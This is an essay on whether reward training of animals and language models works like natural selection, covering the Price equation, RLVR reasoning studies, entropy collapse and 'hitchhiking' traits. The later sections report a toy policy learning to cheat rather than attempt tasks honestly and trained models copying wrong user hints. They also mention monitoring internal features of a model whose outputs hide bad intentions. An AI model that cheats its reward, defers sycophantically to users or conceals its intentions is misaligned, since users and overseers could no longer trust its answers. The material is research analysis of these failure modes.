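A gene acts as a template, so a chance change in it also appears in later copies. Biologists call such a thing a replicator, a term from Richard Dawkins that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, covers any entity that has copies. A lever press is over in a second, and the rat produces the next one without using the first as a template.

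In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) looked for a definition of selection that would fit biological evolution, the immune system and operant learning. They defined it as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction makes some variants replicate more than others. Evolution and immunity fit fairly easily. Immune cells with a successful antibody divide, and their descendants make much the same antibody. Operant learning is harder, and Tonneau and Sokolowski object that the things Hull and colleagues count as replicators in learning do not replicate.

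The immune system shows that a single lifetime is long enough for selection. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that it can come to recognize substances that neither the individual nor any ancestor has encountered. But reinforcement learning seems to lack the copying involved in immune selection.

In *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, Baum answers that copying is only one way for something to recur. He argues that an evolutionary process needs variation, recurrence and selection. Darwin's theory required only that the traits of one generation tend to reappear in the next. Baum suggests that if scientists had taken learning as their standard example of evolution, they would have seen at once that copying is a special case of recurrence.

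Baum calls the things that recur substitutable variants, which do the same job and can replace one another. Examples are different versions of a gene, or catching termites with the fingers, a leaf, a stick or a leaf stem. An animal's time is limited, so if it uses the stick more often, it must use the other methods less. For Baum, selection occurs when variants recur at different rates because their effects differ.

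His definition does identify something that learning shares with inheritance. If a rat happens to use its left paw on a rewarded press, it may well use that paw again, just as Skinner's pigeons repeated whatever they were doing when the food arrived. The earlier press is therefore one cause of the later one's resemblance to it. But retention works differently. Moths all die, so a color can last only if moths of that color have offspring. A Cross learner's actions stay stored without having to reproduce, and when it takes an action and gets no reward, its probability of taking that action again stays the same.

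The definition is also very broad. Suppose a river splits around an island. The two channels compete for a limited flow, and the one that carries more water cuts deeper and so carries even more. The channels are substitutable, and their effects on the riverbed determine how much water each gets later. If the river counts as an evolutionary process, showing that learning counts too would not establish much.

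Another possible answer is that something inside the brain does get copied. Hamidi and Deacon review several theories of this kind. Gerald Edelman, who helped establish the selection theory of immunity, proposed a similar theory of the nervous system called neural Darwinism, but few researchers adopted it. More recently, Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues have proposed that brains copy patterns of activity, which wouldn't require cells or connections to multiply. In a 2021 computer model by Dániel Czégel and others in this group, many small networks each produced a sequence of activity that stood for a solution to a puzzle. The patterns behind better solutions spread to neighboring networks. The model went through long periods without progress, much as people do when solving problems.

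Hamidi and Deacon call such mechanisms "admittedly hypothetical", although they cite arguments that known changes in neural connections could produce them. The models show that a brain could contain replicators, but not whether a pigeon's brain does. The same is true of McDowell's virtual animals, whose behaviors have parents only because he programmed them that way.

We know how a language model is trained. A policy-gradient update replaces one set of parameters with another, and the program can then discard the answers it sampled. No answer copies itself, so anyone who calls this training a form of selection has to rely on something like Baum's broader notion of recurrence.

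### Can one organism be a population?

The biologist Richard Lewontin distinguished variational change from transformational change. In variational change, the individuals in a group stay the same but some kinds become more common, as when dark moths replace pale ones. In transformational change, the individuals themselves change, as when all the children in a class grow taller. Thorndike's experiments look transformational, because the same cat escaped the box faster over repeated trials.

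The Price equation cannot show which description is right, because its terms depend on what we count as a member. Suppose 100 rats all have the policy from the three-action example, and each follows the replicator equation for one step of 0.1. Then the probability of action 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.2078 in every rat.

| Members of the population | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 rats | 0 | 0.0078 |
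| The three actions within one rat | 0.0078 | 0 |

If the rats are the members of the population, selection among them has nothing to act on because they do not differ from one another, and all of the change is transformational. If the actions are the members, none of them changes, and one becomes more common. Both calculations are correct, so the case for treating actions as a population has to come from how the actions behave.

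Baum describes an individual's potential behavior as a pool in which variants compete for time. He credits Skinner with bringing this way of thinking into psychology, where researchers had tended to treat differences between responses as error and average them out. One difficulty is that the pool never exists all at once. A biologist could in principle catch every moth in a wood on one night, but a rat does one thing at a time. Baum's solution is to observe the animal long enough to get an adequate sample, but not so long that its habits change much. This works for a practiced pigeon, but poorly for a cat that takes 160 seconds to escape its box on one trial and 30 on the next. It works best for a language model, because a researcher can hold the parameters fixed and sample thousands of answers.

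Chance offers a further test. In a finite population, the shares of different types drift even if all types do equally well, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. A Cross learner's probabilities drift too. If every action always earns a reward of 1, the expected change in each probability is zero, but each trial still raises the probability of whichever action the learner chose. For an action with probability x, the variance of the change in one trial is:

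α²x(1 − x)

In the standard model of genetic drift, a type with share x in a population of N individuals, each carrying one copy of the gene, has this variance per generation:

x(1 − x)/N

The two are equal when N = 1/α². A Cross learner with a step size of 0.1 therefore drifts about as fast per trial as a population of 100 does per generation. In the long run, one action takes over by chance alone. So a learner's probabilities can resemble a population's shares in their random changes as well as their average ones.

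GRPO fails this test. When all eight answers in a group are right, the group contributes nothing to the update, whereas a real population whose members were equally fit would keep drifting.

A biologist can trace the descendants of one dark moth, but even in a Cross learner, no lever press is the parent of a later one. The eight answers that a language model gives to a question are a real group that differ in reward, but the next eight come from the updated parameters, and none of them descends from a particular earlier answer. It seems reasonable to treat a set of action probabilities as a population when asking how common each action will become, but not when asking about ancestry.

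In a language model, an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt, because the probabilities of all answers to a given prompt sum to one. An answer to an arithmetic question takes no probability from an answer to a history question. Each prompt therefore has its own pool of variants, although training on one pool can change the others.

### How blind is the variation?

Tonneau and Sokolowski say that reinforcement resembles directed mutation more than natural selection. In directed mutation, useful variants would arise because they are useful, so the environment would influence which variants appear as well as which ones last. Reinforcement also seems to influence which variants appear, since a rat that gets food for pressing a lever soon makes more movements that resemble lever presses.

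But natural selection also affects which variants appear. Once most moths are dark, most new mutations occur in dark moths. A process that builds on past success is directed in the relevant sense only if it also favors new variants that will succeed for some other reason. A Cross learner cannot do this, because its only information about the actions is their current probabilities.

Variation in evolution is not entirely undirected either. Hamidi and Deacon describe random mutation as one source of variation, and list epigenetic and Baldwinian mechanisms as examples of more directed ones. Epigenetic changes alter how genes operate without changing the DNA sequence. In the Baldwin effect, what animals learn during their lives influences which inherited traits later succeed. A little direction in learning would therefore not by itself disqualify learning as selection.

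Deliberate exploration is still blind in Campbell's sense, because the learner cannot tell beforehand whether the action will be rewarded. This is true even when it chooses an action because it has rarely tried it, and it may give up some immediate reward to gain that information.

Planning is a more serious difficulty. Hamidi and Deacon accept that an agent can find solutions quickly by looking ahead if it has an accurate enough model of its environment, can represent possible solutions and can check them with reasonable effort. If someone tells the learner in the three-action example that the mean rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it can switch completely to action 3, which raises its expected reward from 0.41 to 0.8 before it has received any reward.

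The whole switch still counts as selection under the Price equation. Action 3's share goes from 0.2 to 1, so its relative fitness is 5, and the other two actions have fitness zero. The covariance between fitness and being action 3 is 0.2 × 5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which equals the rise in its share. We would get the same figures if thousands of rewards had gradually produced the change.

Campbell could trace the ability to plan to earlier selection, and Skinner could do the same for the habit of following advice. But the consequences of action 3 did not select it on this occasion, because they had not happened yet.

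Language models combine blind and guided variation. The program draws each token at random, using probabilities that do not depend on the score the finished answer will get. But a model that reasons in writing can propose a solution, find an error and try something else before it finishes. Reward then selects among answers that the model has already partly tested.

### Shared weights and credit

Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which works backward from a network's output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. Natural selection includes no such calculation. A dark moth that survives can pass on the genes for its color along with others that helped little or not at all. Selection separates the useful genes from the rest only over many moths, as different combinations of genes do better or worse.

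Hamidi and Deacon compare gradient-based learning to Lamarck's theory of evolution, and contrast both with Darwin's, which relies on random variation. The evolutionary programs they favor keep whatever meets a minimal criterion, such as surviving long enough to reproduce, and don't pass an error signal backward through the system. They don't regard either kind of learning as superior, and suggest that a brain could use both.

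Their contrast fits some kinds of AI training better than others. When a language model learns to predict existing text, each word shows what the model should have produced, so the model does not have to try anything out. Training by reward also uses backpropagation, but only to compute how changing each weight would make a sampled answer more or less likely. Backpropagation does not reveal which part of the answer earned the reward. In GRPO every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useful step in a calculation is reinforced more than a useless remark only because it appears more often in the rewarded answers. A useful gene becomes more common than its neighbors in much the same way. Training by reward thus discovers what works much as natural selection does, but it stores the result differently.

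The way learning is stored also affects the result, because many answers depend on the same weights. Suppose actions 2 and 3 share a parameter that raises both their scores, such as one that makes a chatbot more likely to open with a compliment. The learner takes action 2 and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, REINFORCE raises the shared parameter by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. A Cross learner gets a different result because it has no shared parameters.

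| Action | Before | After, with Cross learning | After, with a shared parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.488 |
| 2 (rewarded) | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.307 |
| 3 (not tried) | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.205 |

With the shared parameter, action 3 becomes more likely even though the learner did not try it and was rewarded for a competing action. It is as if one kind of moth had more offspring because another kind had escaped the birds.

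This objection applies to animals too. A pigeon that has learned to peck a yellow disc will usually peck an orange one, even if it has never been fed for doing so. Skinner could partly account for such cases because an operant is a class of behavior. If we treat "opening with a compliment" as the variant, the learner did try it, and it was rewarded. But behaviors belong to the same operant if they have the same effect on the environment, whereas answers share weights in a neural network because the network processes them in similar ways. A good answer can therefore become less likely because it shares weights with a bad one.

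Defenders of the selection view can instead treat cognitive patterns as the variants. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence in training. On this account, action 3 gained because it uses a pattern that action 2 also uses. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it makes the population much harder to count. Answers are separate pieces of text, while computations in a network can overlap, and an update can change a pattern as well as increase its influence. Without an independent way to identify the patterns, one could explain almost any result by proposing a suitable pattern afterwards.

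### Same equation, same causes or same products

The claim that learning is selection can mean that the same equation describes learning and selection, that the two have the same causal structure, or that they tend to produce the same kinds of behavior. The objections are stronger against some versions of the claim than others.

The claim about equations is true of Cross learning on average, and of the natural gradient when each action has its own score and the steps are small. Neither derivation assumes copying or treats an organism as a population, so objections on those grounds don't affect the claim. Shared weights do matter, because they can make an action's growth depend on rewards for other actions. Planning matters too, since the learner that switched to action 3 on advice did not follow the replicator equation. The Price equation does not help here, because it is an identity and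 so holds in every case.

Two processes share the causal structure of selection only if, in both, variants become more or less common because of their own effects. The objections all concern whether learning meets this condition, and the answer depends partly on how selection is defined. If selection requires replication, as Hull and colleagues propose, ordinary learning does not qualify unless brains turn out to copy something. By Baum's definition, a Cross learner qualifies fully. A neural network is an intermediate case because rewarding one answer can make another more common, and a planner's individual choices may not qualify at all. It is therefore more useful to ask how far selection explains a particular behavior than whether learning in general is selection.

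Baum also distinguishes the history of a behavior from the mechanism that produces it on a given occasion. His example is a woman named Liz, who brushes her teeth before bed. We could explain this by the events that evening, and in her nervous system, that lead her to do it, or by her childhood bedtimes, her father's approval and reprimands, and later visits to the dentist. Selection could explain the history even if the mechanism is nothing like genetic inheritance. But the history alone does not establish whether Liz brushes out of habit or because she expects it to protect her teeth.

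The claim about products requires the least similarity between the processes. Skinner thought operant conditioning could replace the natural selection of behavior as well as supplement it. That could be true even if the two worked by entirely different means, so long as they led to similar behavior. Planning and shared weights therefore matter more to this claim than whether anything gets copied or what counts as a population. A planner can act appropriately in a situation where nobody has acted before, and shared weights can lead a network to acquire behavior that has never been rewarded.

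Biologists usually regard selection between groups as weak, because newcomers from other groups blur the differences between them. Baum thinks a healthy diet is hard to keep up for a similar reason. Its benefits depend on a long series of meals, which an ice cream sundae can interrupt with an immediate reward. The comparison fairly answers the charge that selection analogies are useless, because it suggests adding short-term rewards or reminders to hold the series together. But it is weak evidence for selection, because the same advice follows from the familiar finding that delayed rewards have less effect than immediate ones.

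## Can selection produce behavior that was not already there?

Selection can only favor variants that occur. If training by reward only changes how often a model does things it already did, then reward cannot strengthen a drive that never influences a sampled answer. Skinner faced the same problem with animals, because a trainer cannot reinforce a trick that the animal never performs.

### Shaping

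Skinner's answer was shaping, which means reinforcing rough approximations to the target behavior and gradually requiring closer ones. His 1953 textbook explains how to get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall. The trainer first feeds the bird for turning slightly toward the spot, then for moving closer, then for bringing its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. Skinner said this can take two or three minutes, even if the bird would never have pecked the spot otherwise.

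In a simpler demonstration, Skinner gave a pigeon food whenever it raised its head above a line it seldom reached. The bird soon crossed that line more often and began to cross higher ones.

Suppose the height of the bird's head follows a bell curve with an average of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The head is above 22 cm 16% of the time and above 30 cm about once in 3.5 million observations. If food only changed how often the existing heights occurred, rewarding everything above 22 cm could at most eliminate the lower heights, and the bird would still exceed 30 cm only about once in 550,000 observations. But if the average rises to 22 cm and the spread stays the same, the bird exceeds 24 cm 16% of the time. The trainer can then require 24 cm, and later 26, 28 and 30. If the average keeps rising in the same way, the bird will meet each new standard 16% of the time at first.

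Raising the standard in steps would help even a learner that could only reweight its existing behaviors, but each step would be harder than the last. 14% of the heights above 22 cm are also above 24 cm, but only 0.9% of those above 28 cm are also above 30 cm.

Shaping therefore works best when reinforcing one movement also makes similar, untried movements more likely. A neural network can generalize this way through its shared weights, but a Cross learner cannot.

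### How rare is too rare?

If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in k samples is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p of answering correctly on each try, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is correct, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.

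| Probability of the answer | Chance of appearing in 16 samples | Chance of appearing in 16,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 1.6% |

An answer with probability 0.001 is absent from a group of 16 samples 98.4% of the time, but it is almost certain to appear at least once in a thousand such groups. If it is the only correct answer in its group, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9. The answer may still be rare after one update, especially since the ordinary gradient raises the probability of rare actions slowly.

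*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training cannot reach outputs whose starting probability is exactly zero. Softmax gives every output a probability above zero, so the practical limit is the number of samples. For a drive, the relevant probability is the share of all training answers that it influences, which can be large even if the model never writes the same answer twice.

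### Losing behavior by chance

A learner can also lose a good action before finding out how good it is. Suppose a Cross learner takes action A with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.01. A always gives a reward of 0.5 and B always gives a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each choice of A reduces B's probability by 5%. As long as the learner keeps choosing A, its chances of trying B are 0.01, 0.0095, 0.0090 and so on. These chances never add up to more than 0.2, so the learner has an 82% chance of never trying B. With a step size of 0.01 this chance falls to 13%, and with 0.001 it is practically zero.

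In Cross learning, a policy that always takes the same action is an absorbing state, meaning the learner cannot leave it. When actions are equally good, the policy drifts toward one of these states, and each action's chance of becoming the only one taken equals its starting probability.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, separated selection from chance in natural-gradient learning. For two actions with random rewards and a small step size α, they found that the average change in the first action's probability, x, is:

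αx(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2)(1 − 2x)m

Here r₁ and r₂ are the mean rewards, and m is a positive number that depends on the size and variability of the rewards. The first term is selection, and Fabbricatore and Palyulin compare the second to mutation because it pushes the policy away from always taking the same action. Individual runs also scatter around this average, as gene frequencies do under genetic drift, with a variance roughly proportional to α².

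Reducing the step size to a tenth also reduces selection to a tenth, but it reduces the mutation term and the variance to about a hundredth. Small steps therefore favor the better action, while large steps make learning more random and keep rare actions in use. Cross learning has no mutation term, so it can lose an action permanently. But even with mutation, learning can only revive actions that were already available to the learner.

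### Do trained models solve new problems?

In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reward adds anything new to language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They let each model attempt each problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

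The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the models before reward training) overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

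An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 96% of the problems on average and the trained model only 56%, because it has almost stopped producing the right answer to B.

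A model given many attempts can also guess a correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such questions and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this test used only two problems. They concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

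Distillation, which here means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, improved results however many attempts the model was given. This fits a selection account, because the stronger model supplies variants that the weaker one would rarely produce, much as migrants bring new genes into a population.

### Building new skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied that such tests give a model little reason to learn anything new, because the base model can already solve most of the problems. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to apply 25 functions that alter strings of text, such as by removing repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. The researchers then rewarded the model for correctly predicting the result of applying two functions in a row, and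 tested it on functions they had left out of the reward training.

Accuracy on three functions in a row rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to about 15%. Rewarding the model for single functions left both accuracies near zero. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite trend. On one or two functions, which the starting model could often handle, the lead shrank with more attempts.

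Training on combined problems also helps with less artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69% right, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training. A 30-billion-parameter model got 78% right, compared with 58%.

The skills do not always combine. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training improved separate mathematical skills but did not improve performance on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of solution. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to use more numbers and new arrangements of operations, but it remained weak on some deeply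 nested arrangements.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a small model knew before reward training. The model learned to do arithmetic with made-up symbols by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. None of the models developed a new strategy during reward training on longer problems. Afterward, the forward-only models reached about 60% accuracy, the backward-only models about 50%, and the models that had seen both strategies at least 95%, mainly because they learned which one suited each problem.

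*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) did find new procedures. The model first learned to shorten strings of letters step by step, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then earned reward for reducing a string to the right final letter, but the hardest problems were too long to finish one step at a time. The base model solved none of the problems at the two highest difficulty levels in 1,024 attempts each. During reward training, the model began to merge steps, replacing "bae" directly with "a". With these shortcuts, it could solve many of the hardest problems within 16 attempts.

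The process resembles shaping. Most of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts. The model first got better at the ordinary steps, then found shortcuts and reused them on harder problems, including some harder than any in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly proposes starting with easier problems when there are some that a model never solves.

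Training on wrong answers also mattered. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one right answer and three wrong ones. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among the wrong answers. Training only on the model's own right answers would teach it the shortcut from the one right answer that used it. When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model this way, it accumulated many more invalid shortcuts.

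These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish new combinations of known steps from entirely new approaches. The conditions also differed. Abdulsalam and colleagues set a length limit that favored shortcuts, and merged steps overtook ordinary ones only after about 12,500 training iterations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, which may have been too few for new strategies to appear.

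### How variety disappears

A model needs varied attempts to find new combinations, but reward often makes its answers less varied. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for when this happens. Making a token more likely lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e⁻ᴴ, where H is the current entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. In the three-action example, H is about 1.03 and the threshold is about 0.36, so favoring action 1 (probability 0.5) reduces variety, while favoring action 2 or 3 increases it.

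Cui and colleagues, who traced the loss of entropy to the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage, also found that entropy predicted performance:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. As entropy falls to zero, accuracy approaches a ceiling of b − a. The formula describes training in which nothing is done to preserve variety, so it does not set a limit for reward training in general.

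A few tokens had an outsized effect. At the first training step, the average covariance was 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 for the top 0.02%. When Cui and colleagues restricted updates on high-covariance tokens, the models kept more variety and became more accurate. Penalizing distance from the starting model also stabilized entropy but made performance worse.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found only weak correlations between the covariance and actual changes in entropy. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared saved versions of models from 11 training runs and found that the formula predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, with a typical error of 13% in the size of the change. Comparing versions further apart may have averaged out some of the noise between single updates.

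Low entropy does not fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues. When they made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Random variation cannot replace a useful approach that the model has almost stopped taking.

### The dispute in late 2026

By late 2026, several studies had found that reward training can make new problems solvable and others harder to solve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* concludes that conflicting results often depend on how well the base model already suits the task. One of its examples is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for an unusually long time and reported lasting gains on some difficult programming problems and unfamiliar tasks, while performance on others leveled off.

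Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The table shows the share of test problems the model could solve in 128 attempts after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
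| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The gains from training on hard problems are small, and the gain on MATH-500 is a single problem. The pattern was clearer with longer training, up to 2,048 steps, as the model solved more and more of the problems the base model had failed to solve. But it also lost the ability to solve easier ones, so its overall score fell. An overall score can therefore hide newly solved problems.

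*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar exchange. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. Part of such a gain could be luck. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in 1,000 has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and even without training it has a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 attempts. Luck is less likely to explain the results of Nguyen and colleagues, because the gain grew steadily and did not appear in the same way after training on all the problems.

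Skeptics also point out that reward training changes little inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that reward training changed internal features much less than training on example answers did. But a model can combine existing features in a new way, as the string-shortening model did with known steps.

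The loss of rare solutions may also be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends identifying problems that the base model solves only occasionally and protecting those solutions during training. It treats preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate goals, which a single reward for correct answers does not distinguish.

The evidence suggests that reward can do more than reweight complete behaviors that a model already produces at a noticeable rate, but that training still needs some successful attempts and usable parts to start from. A drive that never appears whole in training could therefore still develop from parts that do appear, although these experiments built skills and did not test for drives. Most also used small models, so they are weak evidence about how far longer training could take larger ones.

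### Small differences at the start

When several behaviors are equally rewarded, the ordinary gradient increases the lead of whichever starts out more likely, so the starting model can determine which one becomes dominant. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrated this in 2026 with a toy softmax policy that had three actions, two of them equally good.

The effect can be large. Suppose the two good actions start with probabilities of 1.1% and 1.0%, and the third action earns nothing. Once the policy succeeds 99% of the time, the good actions have probabilities of about 79% and 20%. If they start at 2% and 1%, they end up at about 97% and 2%. The same math applies to two motives that lead to equally good answers.

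Geodesic also simulated training with random samples, starting the two good actions at the same probability. Different runs came to favor different actions, depending on which one the policy happened to sample early. The results varied more when the policy took larger steps based on fewer samples. Geodesic cautions that the model covers only one task and does not prove that language models behave this way.

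A head start for one behavior can also delay the switch to another that earns more reward. In another version, honest attempts earned 0.8 on average, because the model could complete only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earned 1. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the policy first learned to make honest attempts, but switched to cheating with enough further training. With a step size of 0.1, the exact ordinary gradient takes about 25,000 updates to raise cheating from 0.1% to 50%, whereas the replicator equation would take about 350. With random samples the switch can come much sooner, because a few early successes at cheating may be enough to start it.

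## Why traits nobody rewarded can spread during training

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing parents only for tameness. Within a few generations many of the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter snouts.

Soubki and colleagues argue that training by reward can have the same effect on language models. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common, by shifting probability between answers that have it and answers that lack it. Hitchhiking differs from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, because it can happen even when the scoring is perfect.

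### The Price equation for one training step

The population consists of every possible pair of a prompt and an answer. Each pair's probability P is the chance of that prompt times the chance that the model gives that answer to it. An update changes P to P′, so the pair's relative fitness is w = P′/P.

Let z be the pair's trait score before the update and z + Δz its score afterwards. The average trait score is Σ P z before the update and Σ P′(z + Δz) after it. Since P′ = wP, the change in the average is:

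Δz̄ = Σ P w (z + Δz) − Σ P z = E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz)

The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of w is 1. This means that E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The derivation requires that no answer goes from zero probability to a positive one, and softmax guarantees this.

For any trait visible in the text, such as an opening compliment, Δz is zero for every pair, so the transmission term is zero and the whole change comes from selection. Only traits measured from the model's internal activity can have a nonzero transmission term.

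Reward does not appear in the equation. Since w is an answer's actual change in probability, whatever the cause, the equation can hold exactly without showing that reward caused the change.

### A trait with no effect on reward

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a policy small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. For each of 512 prompts, the policy chose among 16 actions, all equally likely at the start. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning reward, and some actions had a trait that did not affect reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how closely it was associated with quality, then trained the policy for 2,000 GRPO updates.

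As the policy earned more reward during training, the trait became more common when it was associated with high quality and less common when it was associated with low quality. The trait could not spread if no action had it.

A trait that merely accompanies success can spread only to a limited extent. Suppose half the actions are good, and the trait appears in 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If training eliminates every bad action and keeps the good ones in their original proportions, the trait's share rises from 50% to 60% and then stops.

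Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so researchers must estimate the covariance from samples. Soubki and colleagues used the simulation to check how many samples this takes. With at least 64 samples per update, the estimated total change in the trait's share was within 0.0052 of the true value. With fewer, the error reached 0.024.

### Copying the user's hint

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. In some training runs, each question came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Other runs had no hints. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they agreed with the hint.

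The researchers tested the trained models on 512 new questions, each asked with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested another wrong option. A model that chose B 60% of the time when the user suggested B, and 10% of the time when the user suggested C, would score 0.5. A model that ignored hints would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

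Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with less accurate hints or none, the effect was close to zero. The Price estimates, added up over the 100 updates and averaged over three runs, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The pattern makes sense given how much reward copying could earn. A model that always copies the hint is right as often as the hint is, while one that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Suppose a model copies in half its answers and guesses in the rest, and each update follows the replicator equation with a step size of 0.1.

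| Hints that are right | Mean reward for copying | Mean reward for guessing | Share of copying after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.496 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.506 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.513 |

Copying a fairly reliable hint helped a weak model get answers right, so it is quite different from the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes, which did not make the foxes any tamer. Both traits still count as hitchhikers, because the definition depends only on what the reward explicitly targets.

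To prevent unwanted traits, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer has one. If the trait only accompanies success, even a small penalty could favor equally good answers without it. If the trait helps to produce success, the penalty has to outweigh that help. With hints that are right 75% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5 for copying to earn less than guessing. Either way, developers would first have to know which trait to look for.

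### Features inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that do not appear in the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied it to layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, about halfway through the model, and scored each answer on a feature by that feature's highest activation anywhere in the answer.

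Before training, they measured how each feature correlated with correct answers to school mathematics problems. They then chose 15 features to follow:

- five with the strongest positive correlations, of about 0.25 to 0.27
- five with the strongest negative correlations, of about −0.37 to −0.40
- five controls with correlations close to zero

The researchers trained only the layers after layer 12, so the same answer always produced the same activity at layer 12. This kept the transmission term at zero.

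Over 20 updates, the features that had correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The controls changed temporarily at times but stayed close to their starting levels overall. Across three runs, the Price estimates for single updates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes, with a slope of 1.02, where 1 would mean that they matched in size on average.

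The features had no labels, so the experiment does not show whether any of them represented something like a motive. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motivations as high-level features that come between a model's input and its choice of words, and discusses the hypothesis that training reinforces these features along with the answers they help to produce. The result for the 15 features is compatible with this hypothesis, but the features could equally represent something mundane, such as a layout common in correct solutions.

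Soubki and colleagues suggest that a reliable feature for misalignment, if researchers found one, would let them monitor a model whose outputs hid its bad intentions. But they acknowledge that freezing the early layers may be impractical in real training. Without the freeze, the model could come to represent the same concept differently, and researchers might have to identify the feature again after each stage of training.

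### Accounting and forecasting

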